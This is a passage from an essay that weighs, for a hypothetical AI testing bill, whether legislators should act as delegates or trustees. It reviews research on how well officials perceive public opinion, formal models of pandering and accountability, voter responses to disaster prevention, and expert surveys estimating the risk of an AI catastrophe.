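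The errors were also larger in offices that relied more on business and conservative groups, and in offices that took a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. Estimates were more accurate in places with strong trade unions. These are only correlations, and nearly all the business groups in the survey took conservative positions, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not separate the effect of money from that of ideology.

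Two experiments in the same survey give more direct evidence about cause. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill, and they considered letters from a company's employees more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary citizens. The other asked an embarrassing question indirectly to encourage honest answers. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and said how many of the four had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor. With so few respondents, however, the true share could be anything from almost none to almost all. Gaining a new perspective also doesn't necessarily mean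 that an aide changed a recommendation.

### Does accurate information change votes?

If legislators depart from public opinion because they don't know what it is, telling them what their constituents think should bring their votes closer to it. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this in New Mexico. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because the recipients were chosen at random, this gap is unlikely to reflect prior differences in how attentive legislators were.

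Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 sitting legislators to use an online dashboard showing their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

Delivery probably explains some of the difference. The New Mexico legislators received a result for their own district, whereas those in Kalla and Porter's study had to open a dashboard. If nine in ten never open it, even excellent information can hardly affect the group as a whole. But delivery can't be the full explanation, because the legislators who did open the dashboard didn't learn from it either.

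Timing and subject seem more important. The New Mexico survey concerned specific proposals that were about to come to a vote, and few legislators can have known beforehand what their districts thought of them. Kalla and Porter's dashboard covered national issues on which most politicians had long held positions and impressions of local opinion. A figure that contradicts a settled impression is easy to dismiss as a bad poll. The experiments also do not strictly contradict each other, because Butler and Nickerson measured votes and Kalla and Porter measured beliefs.

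Correcting a politician's mistaken belief may also fail to change their position because the belief was not the reason for it. Adam Thal, speaking in the same Niskanen Center programme as Furnas, reported that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting them doesn't change their opinions. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023) describes a survey experiment in which a correction did work. State legislators vastly overestimated how undemocratic the other party's voters were, and learning the truth made them less willing to support undemocratic practices themselves. Plausibly, fear of the other side had been part of their motive, so removing it changed their attitude.

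The AI testing bill looks more like the New Mexico case than the dashboard one. It is new, it would come to a vote on a particular day, and few members have staked their reputations on it. A district poll delivered in the week before the vote might well move some members, especially those who had assumed their constituents had no view. It would do little to a member who opposed the tests for other reasons and already knew that most constituents favoured them.

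### Do officials listen to experts?

Officials have responded rather better in similar experiments with expert findings. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States and showed them established research findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the evidence would sometimes please Democrats and sometimes Republicans. The policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence in either case. This is encouraging, since people often resist evidence against their own side's views.

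Lee measured what officials said in a survey, which did not commit them to act. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they learned them. Another measured what governments did. The researchers presented some mayors with evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters is a simple and effective policy, and those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

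The mayors were also moderately good judges of evidence. They valued studies with large samples more than those with small ones, but did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries, although a policy that works in one setting may fail in another.

These experiments don't show that legislators will defer to experts on AI. A reminder letter costs little, brings in money and has no organised opponents, and the mayor can see within a year or so whether it worked. None of this is true of a rule on testing frontier models. Lee's findings were also established, while specialists dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is. Most importantly, neither experiment set experts against voters or donors, so they show only that officials will use expert information when they have it and nobody is pressing them to do otherwise.

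### Free of voters, but not of pressure

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that legislators tend to follow business managers on subjects few voters care about. Culpepper, a political scientist, studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set the rules on corporate takeovers. Company managers generally got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributes to the subject's low salience. Because few voters care about takeover law, politicians gain little by mastering it and reporters have little reason to cover it. Managers care a great deal, understand the law well and can lobby continuously. Legislators and journalists defer to their expertise because few other people have any. Governments may also leave the details to informal working groups where managers have the strongest voice. When an issue becomes salient, as executive pay did, politicians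 can win votes by challenging business, and managers lose much of this advantage.

Deferring to experts is complicated because the people who know most about a frontier AI model work for the company that built it. On a quiet issue, a member who sincerely wants expert advice may get most of it from people with a stake in the vote, and may not notice because the advice is competent and often correct. Members who are free of voters therefore don't necessarily exercise independent judgment. Burke himself went from depending on the voters of Bristol to depending on a patron at Malton.

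Research that measures the influence of citizens and organised interests together partly supports Culpepper. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. It found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on whether a policy was adopted once the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups were taken into account. But average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway, and the influence of the two groups is hard to separate statistically. The data also cover only questions that pollsters asked, which leaves out many of the issues that get the least public attention, where Culpepper would expect business to have the most influence.

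Switzerland allows a more direct comparison, because Swiss voters decide many of the same proposals as their parliament. Nathalie Giger and Heike Klüver, in *Voting Against Your Constituents?* (2016), compared the votes of 448 members of parliament with the results of 118 referendums. Legislators with links to groups that defend their own members' economic interests voted against their constituents more often, while those with links to groups that promote a cause did so less often. The effect of outside pressure therefore depends largely on which groups have organised. On AI, lobbying by a safety organisation may do more than local voters do to bring a legislator's vote into line with local opinion.

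Other evidence suggests that legislators favour citizens over business. Between April 2021 and March 2022, 1,057 members of national parliaments in 47 democracies answered questions about imaginary trade agreements, a response rate of 8.4 percent. On an 11-point scale, they gave an agreement 1.4 points more support when the population favoured it and business associations opposed it than when the positions were reversed. They gave an agreement that raised wages and cut profits 2.3 points more support than one that did the opposite. The preference for citizens was stronger among left-wing legislators and those who saw themselves as delegates. In the experiment that varied public and business support, it disappeared among the most right-wing legislators.

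These results fit Culpepper's account better than they first appear to. The questionnaire told legislators what the public and business wanted in the same sentence, whereas on a low-salience issue they hear much less from the public than from business. The experiments suggest that many legislators lean towards citizens when they know what citizens want, as also happened in New Mexico, and that business wins low-salience issues largely because citizens are silent. Companies can also lose this advantage when they disagree among themselves, since each side then gives legislators arguments against the other.

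### What citizens say they want

Martini and Marzi (2026), in *Citizens' Preferences for Representation Styles*, found citizens almost evenly split between preferring delegates and trustees in a January 2025 survey of about 15,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that members of parliament who disagree with their party's voters should follow those voters and 10 meant that they should follow their own judgment. Forty-two percent leaned towards the delegate, 43 percent towards the trustee and 15 percent chose the midpoint. Support for delegates was highest in Belgium, at 52 percent. In Burke's own country, 56 percent leaned towards trustees.

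Satisfaction with democracy predicted the answers better than education or left-right ideology did. People who were fully satisfied stood about one point closer to the trustee end than people who were completely dissatisfied, while voters for populist parties leaned towards delegates. Martini and Marzi conclude that these preferences may depend less on principle than on how well people think the system is working. If they are right, a legislator cannot treat support for trustees as lasting permission to act alone, because that support may fall when trust does. People might also answer differently about technical or dangerous subjects, which the question did not cover.

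Legislators themselves are more inclined to trust their own judgment. Häfner (2025), in *Conceptions of Democracy and Styles of Representation Among Legislators*, analysed surveys that asked 492 German state and federal legislators and 361 American state legislators how a legislator should vote when his or her own position, the party's and the voters' conflict. About 62 percent of the Germans and 51 percent of the Americans put their own position first. Most of the remaining Germans put the party first, but nearly all the remaining Americans chose the voters. Only 5.6 percent of the American legislators who received the survey answered it, so the exact split is uncertain. Legislators who thought governments should stick to their plans despite majority opposition were more likely to put their own position first, which suggests that the choice is partly a matter of conviction and not only of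 electoral tactics. The errors that Broockman and Skovron measured are a serious problem for the Americans who would follow their voters, because legislators who misjudge their district's views will misrepresent it even if they sincerely try to follow them.

What people say about representation in general is also a poor guide to how they judge a particular vote. *The Public's Concept of Representation* (Doherty 2015) used a 2010 survey of 1,542 Americans. When respondents considered a conflict between what a district wants and what its representative thinks is best for it, 43 percent leaned towards the representative's judgment. When the conflict concerned the whole country, 51 percent did. A few minutes later, they read about a member of Congress who voted on a bill to cap carbon emissions. Some read that 60 percent of the district supported the bill but the member thought it would be bad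 for the district, and others read the reverse. Respondents then read that the member had voted for or against the bill, and rated him from 0 to 100.

Respondents rated the member about 10 points lower when he followed his own judgment against the district, and about 8 points lower when he did so against national opinion. Their agreement with the vote mattered much more, raising the rating by 28 to 30 points. Respondents who disliked the vote rated him another 18 points lower if he had also defied the district, while those who liked the vote hardly cared whether he had. Even respondents who had said that representatives should use their own judgment did not rate him higher for doing so.

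A member who supports the testing bill on independent grounds would probably face no such penalty, because most constituents support it too. The penalty would fall on a member who voted against the tests because they concluded, even after careful study, that the tests were useless. Doherty's respondents, however, knew exactly what the district thought and how the member voted, which few constituents will know about an AI bill. They also heard no reasons for the vote, and Doherty notes that earlier research found that a legislator's explanation can change how people react.

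## Do elections punish legislators who act ahead of public opinion?

Doherty's respondents rated a single vote, but voters in a real election choose between two people, usually knowing little about what either has done. Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of how sensible voters would judge an official in that situation and how a sensible official would respond. In these models, voters can punish an official for being right, but only under certain conditions.

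### Why a well-informed politician might follow opinion anyway

In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who was making an issue of Communist infiltration. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, recounts that Warren proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they were not a Communist, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers. Polls showed that a frightened public wanted the law. Kenneth Shotts, a Stanford political economist, thinks Warren's later writings show that he knew it violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. Proposing it anyway was pandering, which means choosing the popular policy despite having good reason to think it is against voters' interests.

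Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron published a model of pandering in 2001. An incumbent who wants both good policy and reelection must choose between two policies. Voters think one of them, the popular policy, is more likely to be right. The incumbent has private information about which is right, and a competent incumbent has better information, but voters can't tell whether theirs is competent. They see the choice and may or may not learn how it turned out before the election. They then vote for whichever of the incumbent and a challenger seems more likely to be competent.

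An example with invented numbers shows why the unpopular choice looks bad even to a careful voter. Suppose the popular policy has a 60 percent chance of being right. Half of all incumbents are competent and always know the right answer, while the other half are weak and get it right 70 percent of the time. If they all followed their own information, competent incumbents would choose the popular policy 60 percent of the time and weak ones 54 percent. An unpopular choice is therefore a slight sign of weakness, and a voter who learns nothing else should lower the estimated chance that the incumbent is competent from 50 percent to about 47. A popular choice should raise it to about 53. That difference is enough to decide a vote between two candidates who otherwise look equally good.

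Learning the outcome removes this bias. In the same example, an incumbent whose policy turns out right has a 59 percent chance of being competent, whichever policy it was, and one whose policy turns out wrong is certainly weak. So if voters are likely to find out in time, incumbents do best by following their information. If voters aren't, an incumbent whose information favours the unpopular policy does better by choosing the popular one. In later work with Scott Ashworth, Shotts called this an "asymmetric burden of proof", in which voters keep an incumbent who did the popular thing unless it proves wrong, but keep one who did the unpopular thing only if it proves right. Voters in the model draw the correct conclusion from the little they can see, but the result is worse policy.

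An incumbent who is far ahead or far behind has less reason to pander, because one choice is unlikely to change the result. Some evidence supports this. Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999, and Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani 2022) extends the 2001 model to events that politicians foresee but cannot control, such as a currency crisis. In the extended model, a large enough event, good or bad, decides the election, so the incumbent never panders. Incumbents pander only when the event is moderate and the popular choice might rescue a candidate who is likely to lose or protect one who is likely to win. A member of Congress who expects the economy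 to decide the next election may therefore have more freedom on AI policy than polls on AI suggest.

### The price of leading

Because the testing bill is popular, leading becomes risky only when the member wants to go further than constituents do. Suppose the district likes a new AI assistant, and an amendment to the bill would keep it off the market for a year while testers examine it. Most constituents oppose the delay, but the member is 80 percent sure that it is right. Following opinion means voting against the amendment, and leading means voting for it. The member's chances of re-election, which are constructed for illustration, are:

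| | Voters don't learn who was right | Voters learn that leading was right | Voters learn that leading was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member leads | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Member follows | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If voters learn the outcome before the election, leading gives the member a 0.68 chance of re-election (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and following gives 0.32. If the chance that they learn it is *q*, the member's overall chance is 0.4(1 − *q*) + 0.68*q* from leading and 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.32*q* from following. Even a legislator who is 80 percent sure and cares only about re-election does better by following opinion unless *q* is more than 0.2/0.56, or about 0.36.

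The penalty for leading public opinion is smaller when few constituents notice the vote. If the outcome stays unknown, a legislator's chance of reelection might then be 0.49 for leading and 0.51 for following, a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.2. This lowers the threshold for *q* to 0.02/0.38, or about 0.05.

However, *q* is probably even lower for a measure that prevents disasters. If the delay works, no disaster happens, but in most years none would have happened without it either. Voters mainly learn the answer when Congress rejects the amendment and a disaster follows. At the 1 percent annual risk assumed earlier for the testing bill, that would happen in about 2 percent of two-year terms, which is below even the lower threshold.

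The formula slightly understates the leader's disadvantage, because a disaster can show that a member who voted against the delay was wrong, but two years without one can't show that a member who voted for it was right. Allowing for this, a member who follows opinion on a salient issue has about a 0.59 chance of re-election, and one who leads has 0.40. On the low-salience issue the chances are about 0.50 and 0.49. Leading therefore loses votes in both cases, but low salience reduces the loss in re-election chances from 19 percentage points to a little over one. A member who cares at all about preventing the disaster can accept a loss that small. Unfortunately, low salience also reduces the electoral penalty for members who are careless or vote with the companies.

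Better journalism should raise *q*, and Shotts and Ashworth found that it generally reduces pandering. But Snyder describes an exception. Even unbiased commentators make mistakes, and a politician considering a sound but unpopular policy may fear that they will wrongly condemn it just before an election. In some cases, politicians are freer to make the right decision if the press criticises the incumbent only on overwhelming evidence. This exception could well matter for AI, since few reporters can check claims about an AI system's dangerous abilities.

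### Which decisions to leave to whom

If elections sometimes push officials towards the wrong choice, it might be better to let somebody else decide. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares decisions made by direct public vote, by officials who must seek re-election, and by officials who need not. Maskin and Tirole call the last group "judges", but most of their argument also applies to appointed regulators. In their model, officials know which policy is right, and voters worry more about officials' motives than their competence. A "congruent" official wants what informed voters would want, and a "noncongruent" one wants the opposite. Officials also care about staying in office and about their legacy.

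Suppose that voters will not learn the outcome before the next election and that officials value office above everything else. Every official facing reelection then picks the popular policy. Say the public's first guess is right 60 percent of the time and 80 percent of officials share the public's interests. Over two decisions, direct voting would get 1.2 right on average. An elected official would pander on the first and, with no further election to face, follow his or her own preference on the second, which gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A judge, who never faces election, would follow his or her own preference on both and get 1.6. If the percentages were reversed, direct voting would do best. The elected official always falls in between because he or she panders once and acts like a judge once.

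Elected officials do better when a decision matters enough to them that they would risk their seats over it. They then act on their own convictions, and voters can remove those whose choices look suspicious. Maskin and Tirole give the decision to go to war as an example. They would assign technical decisions to judges because the public's first guess is less reliable on technical subjects, and because finding out the truth takes effort that is wasted if the official can't safely act on it. Polling takes less effort, so a politician has an incentive to study public opinion instead of the problem.

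AI safety is both momentous and technical, so this advice points in opposite directions. The case for unelected officials seems stronger to the extent that the model relies on officials' desire for a legacy, because a legislator who prevents a disaster that nobody notices won't get much of one. But unelected officials are only as good as their motives, and a regulator who came from a company that builds frontier AI models may be less than 80 percent likely to share the public's aims. Elections also restrain bad officials. Maskin and Tirole show that when voters have a moderate chance of learning the outcome, an official who doesn't share the public's aims will sometimes pander, which benefits the public because the official then does what voters want.

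*Delegates or trustees* (Fox and Shotts, 2009) finds that voters who put competence first encourage legislators to act as trustees, while voters who put ideological agreement first encourage them to act as delegates. Voters who mainly want proof that a member is on their side look for votes that match their own opinions, so the member casts those votes. Voters who already know where the member stands can judge ability instead, and will forgive a vote that looks odd. The paper finds that voters are most likely to select on competence when they have little uncertainty about politicians' preferences, and that they may even reward a trustee who does not share their ideology.

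Party labels tell voters little about a member's views on AI. A voter who sees a member oppose the testing bill cannot easily tell whether the member studied the issue carefully or is being loyal to a donor. On this theory, members who want freedom to use their judgment on AI should first make their aims and sources of money unusually clear.

### Pandering in the laboratory

Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, turned Maskin and Tirole's model into a game and had 110 people at the University of Pittsburgh, mostly undergraduates, play it for money. Each round paired a politician, who knew which of two policies was right, with a voter, who knew only that policy A was right 60 percent of the time. The voter saw the politician's choice, but not whether it was right, before voting. In every version of the game, winning was worth more to the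 politician than choosing the preferred policy.

The voters behaved roughly as the theory predicts, re-electing 87 percent of politicians who chose the popular policy and 55 percent of those who chose the less popular one. The politicians mostly did not respond to this incentive. Fifty-nine percent of the participants never pandered, and only 18 percent pandered at least half the times they could have. In the version with the largest reward for winning, pandering would have earned them more on average, yet most still chose the policy they preferred.

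This result is encouraging, but students playing for a few dollars are poor stand-ins for members of Congress, who hold office because they are good at winning elections. In the version of the game with the larger reward, politicians who shared the voter's interests chose the popular policy against their own information in 11 percent of early rounds and 25 percent of late ones, so some were learning to pander. The few participants who described the electoral incentive in their own words pandered about half the time. The finding about voters is more useful, since ordinary people make up the electorate. Voters in the game penalised unpopular choices, but less than strictly rational voters would, because about half of them kept the incumbent anyway.

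Woon also let the participants choose the rules for a final bonus. On average, they would have earned most by freeing the politician from re-election, but only half chose this when the reward for winning was larger, and a quarter when it was smaller. Many of the others wanted to keep elections because elections were familiar, or wanted to decide for themselves. If a legislature followed Maskin and Tirole's reasoning and handed AI safety to an independent body, the public might dislike the arrangement even if it worked.

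### Do voters reward prevention?

Researchers can test this outside the laboratory with natural disasters, which happen often enough to compare government spending before and after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Counties that received more relief after disasters gave more votes to the president's party. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the party's vote share, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

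The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Yet preparedness was good value. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent there over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, averted $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. Counting later years as well, and allowing for interest and wear, they put the total at about $15 for each dollar. These are averages for the projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably avert less damage. But even a third of the $15 estimate would repay the cost several times over.

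Healy and Malhotra's further tests suggest that voters' failure to reward disaster preparedness isn't fully explained by their inability to see the disasters it prevents. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, or especially large ones. They rewarded relief payments to individuals, but not collective relief such as grants to clear debris. If people mainly reward direct payments to themselves, legislators are unlikely to win many votes by supporting AI safety, since testing a frontier model gives everyone a little protection but no money.

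Distrust could produce the same pattern. In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019), voters cannot see politicians' motives. Fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates even though they know those incumbents spend too little on prevention. A levee might protect the town or enrich a contractor, and voters cannot easily tell which until there is a flood. Similarly, a testing requirement might prevent a disaster or protect large AI companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford the tests.

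*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) is the main challenge to this pessimistic view. Gilens and his colleagues point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent gave priority to preventing disasters and 20 percent to relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Hearing opposing arguments reduced support for prevention only modestly, and many respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic does not explain them.

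Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had declined to. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. To check whether people would act on these views, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had put 11 of these on general-election ballots, and voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the gap amounts to about one measure, but the results give no sign that voters dislike paying for prevention.

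These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done, and people voting on a ballot measure can read a description of it. But in an ordinary election, few people know how much the president spent on flood control in their county. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters fail to reward preparedness spending because it gets little publicity, not because they are indifferent. Similarly, a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, reported in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), attributed opposition to such spending to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Gilens and colleagues note that the median person in that study, when asked to divide $100 million, gave 48 percent to preparedness.

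Legislators also seem to misjudge how much voters care about disaster preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Sarah Anderson and colleagues, says that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief programmes than about preparing for disasters. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their work on preventing disasters. Voters then never hear about that work and don't reward it at the polls, which seems to confirm the legislators' belief.

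A member who works on AI safety should therefore tell constituents about that work by naming a specific danger and explaining what the measure would do. It is less certain that constituents would reward the member as they reward the imaginary governors. People have seen floods, and the 2021 survey took place during a pandemic. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe that AI caused, so the danger may seem less real to many voters, and opponents can more easily dismiss it.

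### Attention, colleagues and agencies

In the original pandering model, voters don't choose whether they learn a policy's outcome. Devdariani's thesis also considers voters who can choose whether to investigate. When investigating takes moderate effort, they generally look harder at an unpopular policy than at a popular one. This can help an honest leader, because scrutiny may prove the leader right. But it can also tempt a strong incumbent to choose a safe policy that nobody will investigate, and a weak one to choose a policy that attracts attention and hope to be proved right by luck. On AI, this suggests some wariness about the loudest advocates on either side, who may have the least to lose. The analysis also assumes that voters can find the answer, but no amount of attention before an election can show whether a test prevented a disaster that might have happened twenty years later.

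A legislator also decides with hundreds of others. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who each hold some private evidence and discuss it behind closed doors before choosing a policy. Under certain conditions, they misrepresent the evidence to persuade their colleagues to choose the popular policy. They have less reason to do this in a larger group, where each member gets a smaller share of the credit. A large committee that hears evidence on AI in private could therefore be more candid than a small one. In a recorded vote on the House floor, however, every member answers for his or her own vote.

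Legislators can also hand the decision to an agency. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, identify conditions under which delegating to an expert bureaucrat gives politicians some plausible deniability. A member who votes to let an agency decide which AI models are too dangerous to release can blame the agency if it holds back a popular product or lets a dangerous one through. Deferring to experts may be good policy, but it can also let legislators avoid answering for the choice. Constituents can reasonably ask who wrote the agency's standard, who appoints its head, and whether the member will defend its decisions.

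Agencies can also make politicians more honest. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician who proposes a policy and a bureaucrat who may try to replace it, with some fixed chance of success. Good politicians sometimes pander so that they can stay in office and do better things later. A powerful bureaucracy makes staying in office less valuable to them, because it may override them then as well, so they lose their reason to pander now. But bureaucrats can serve special interests, so the level of bureaucratic influence that is best for voters can be an intermediate one, enough to stop the pandering without giving a corrupt official control. The right level for an AI regulator is unknown, since it depends on how many officials would favour the companies, which nobody has measured.

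### What the models leave out

Most of these models contain one official, one decision and voters who care about getting that decision right. Real voters choose a party and a person based on dozens of issues, which is probably why the penalty for a single vote on AI is small. The models also largely leave out lobbying, which matters most when few voters are watching. In the product delay example, a company's promise to fund an opponent could easily hurt the member more than constituents would.

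The models represent conscience only as a number, the value that an official places on good policy or on a legacy. That number can matter more than all the others. A member who would rather lose the seat than contribute to a mass death will vote for the delay at any value of *q*. In Woon's study, 59 percent of participants never pandered, which suggests that some people decline an electoral advantage even when much less is at stake. The basic models also leave out the explanations that Pitkin's theory requires, because officials only choose and voters draw conclusions from their choices.

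The models of Maskin and Tirole and of Lodato and colleagues also treat each decision as either right or wrong, and Maskin and Tirole's basic version counts every mistake equally. But a disaster that kills millions is far worse than a needless one-year delay. A member who is only 20 percent sure that a product is dangerous may still be right to delay it, even though the delay will usually turn out to have been unnecessary and voters who learn this may punish the member. In such cases, the certainty voters demand is a poor guide to how sure a legislator should be before acting.

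In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials also know which policy is right, at least once they have made the effort to find out, so the only problem is getting them to act on what they know. A member of Congress voting on frontier AI does not know which policy is right and cannot find out just by asking specialists, because the specialists disagree.

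## How far do experts agree about catastrophic AI risk?

The median expert on one large panel thinks AI will probably cause a serious accident or attack by 2050. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI could kill a large part of humanity range from almost zero to almost 100%. If a legislator asks experts for one number, the answer will depend heavily on which experts reply and what kind of disaster the question describes.

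### Who counts as an expert?

AI researchers know how the systems work, but many have had little exposure to research on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Safety specialists have studied that question, though some probably chose the field because they were already worried. Economists know how quickly businesses take up new technology, and security officials know what hostile governments might do with it. Forecasting studies also include superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, who may not know much about AI.

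Safety specialists tend to be more worried than other AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew more, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. A legislator who consults only people who have studied AI safety may therefore leave out well-informed sceptics as well as uninformed ones.

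Selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a public Harvard University event on extinction risk from AI, surveyed before it began, put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. Differences in wording and timing explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on extinction are unlikely to represent any wider group.

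Academics may also give low estimates, or none, out of professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting, organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where the academic researchers disliked speculating about the future. The paper traces this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for promising too much. But it adds that researchers now struggle to name a task that AI definitely won't be able to do soon.

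### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

The Harvard comparison comes from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Among the 1,321 who answered the extinction question, the median estimate was 5 percent. The mean was more than three times as high because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more.

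Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction invites alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, complain that the question treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. That complaint is fair, since building AI systems doesn't give anyone practice at making such estimates, but it applies to low estimates as much as high ones.

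The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and good arguments. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the dangers of AI, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change each other's minds. Even without the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. After months of debate, the specialists and the superforecasters disagreed almost as much as before.

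*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. On the AI progress questions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists had given them 24.6 percent.

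Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The AI experts' better record on progress is a reason to take their higher estimates of the danger seriously, but only a limited one. Someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a highly capable system would kill people, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

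### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the organisers of the tournament, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, collected from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of the chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming that AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming that AI can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put it at 1 percent and 10 percent. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate without either assumption as 0.3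 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

These conditional forecasts make experts' record of predicting AI progress more important. In the spring survey, the median LEAP expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. If experts still underestimate the speed of AI progress, their conditional forecasts imply that their overall estimate of the danger is too low.

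*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Queensland, reported much higher figures. It surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 with the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, assuming that companies and governments add no new AI safeguards. For 18 of the 24, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was above 10 percent. It was highest for "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons development, at 21.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that average was 16.9 to 26.4 percent, but individual answers may have varied far more.

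Much of the gap between these panels comes from the definition of a disaster:

| Who answered | What counted as the disaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
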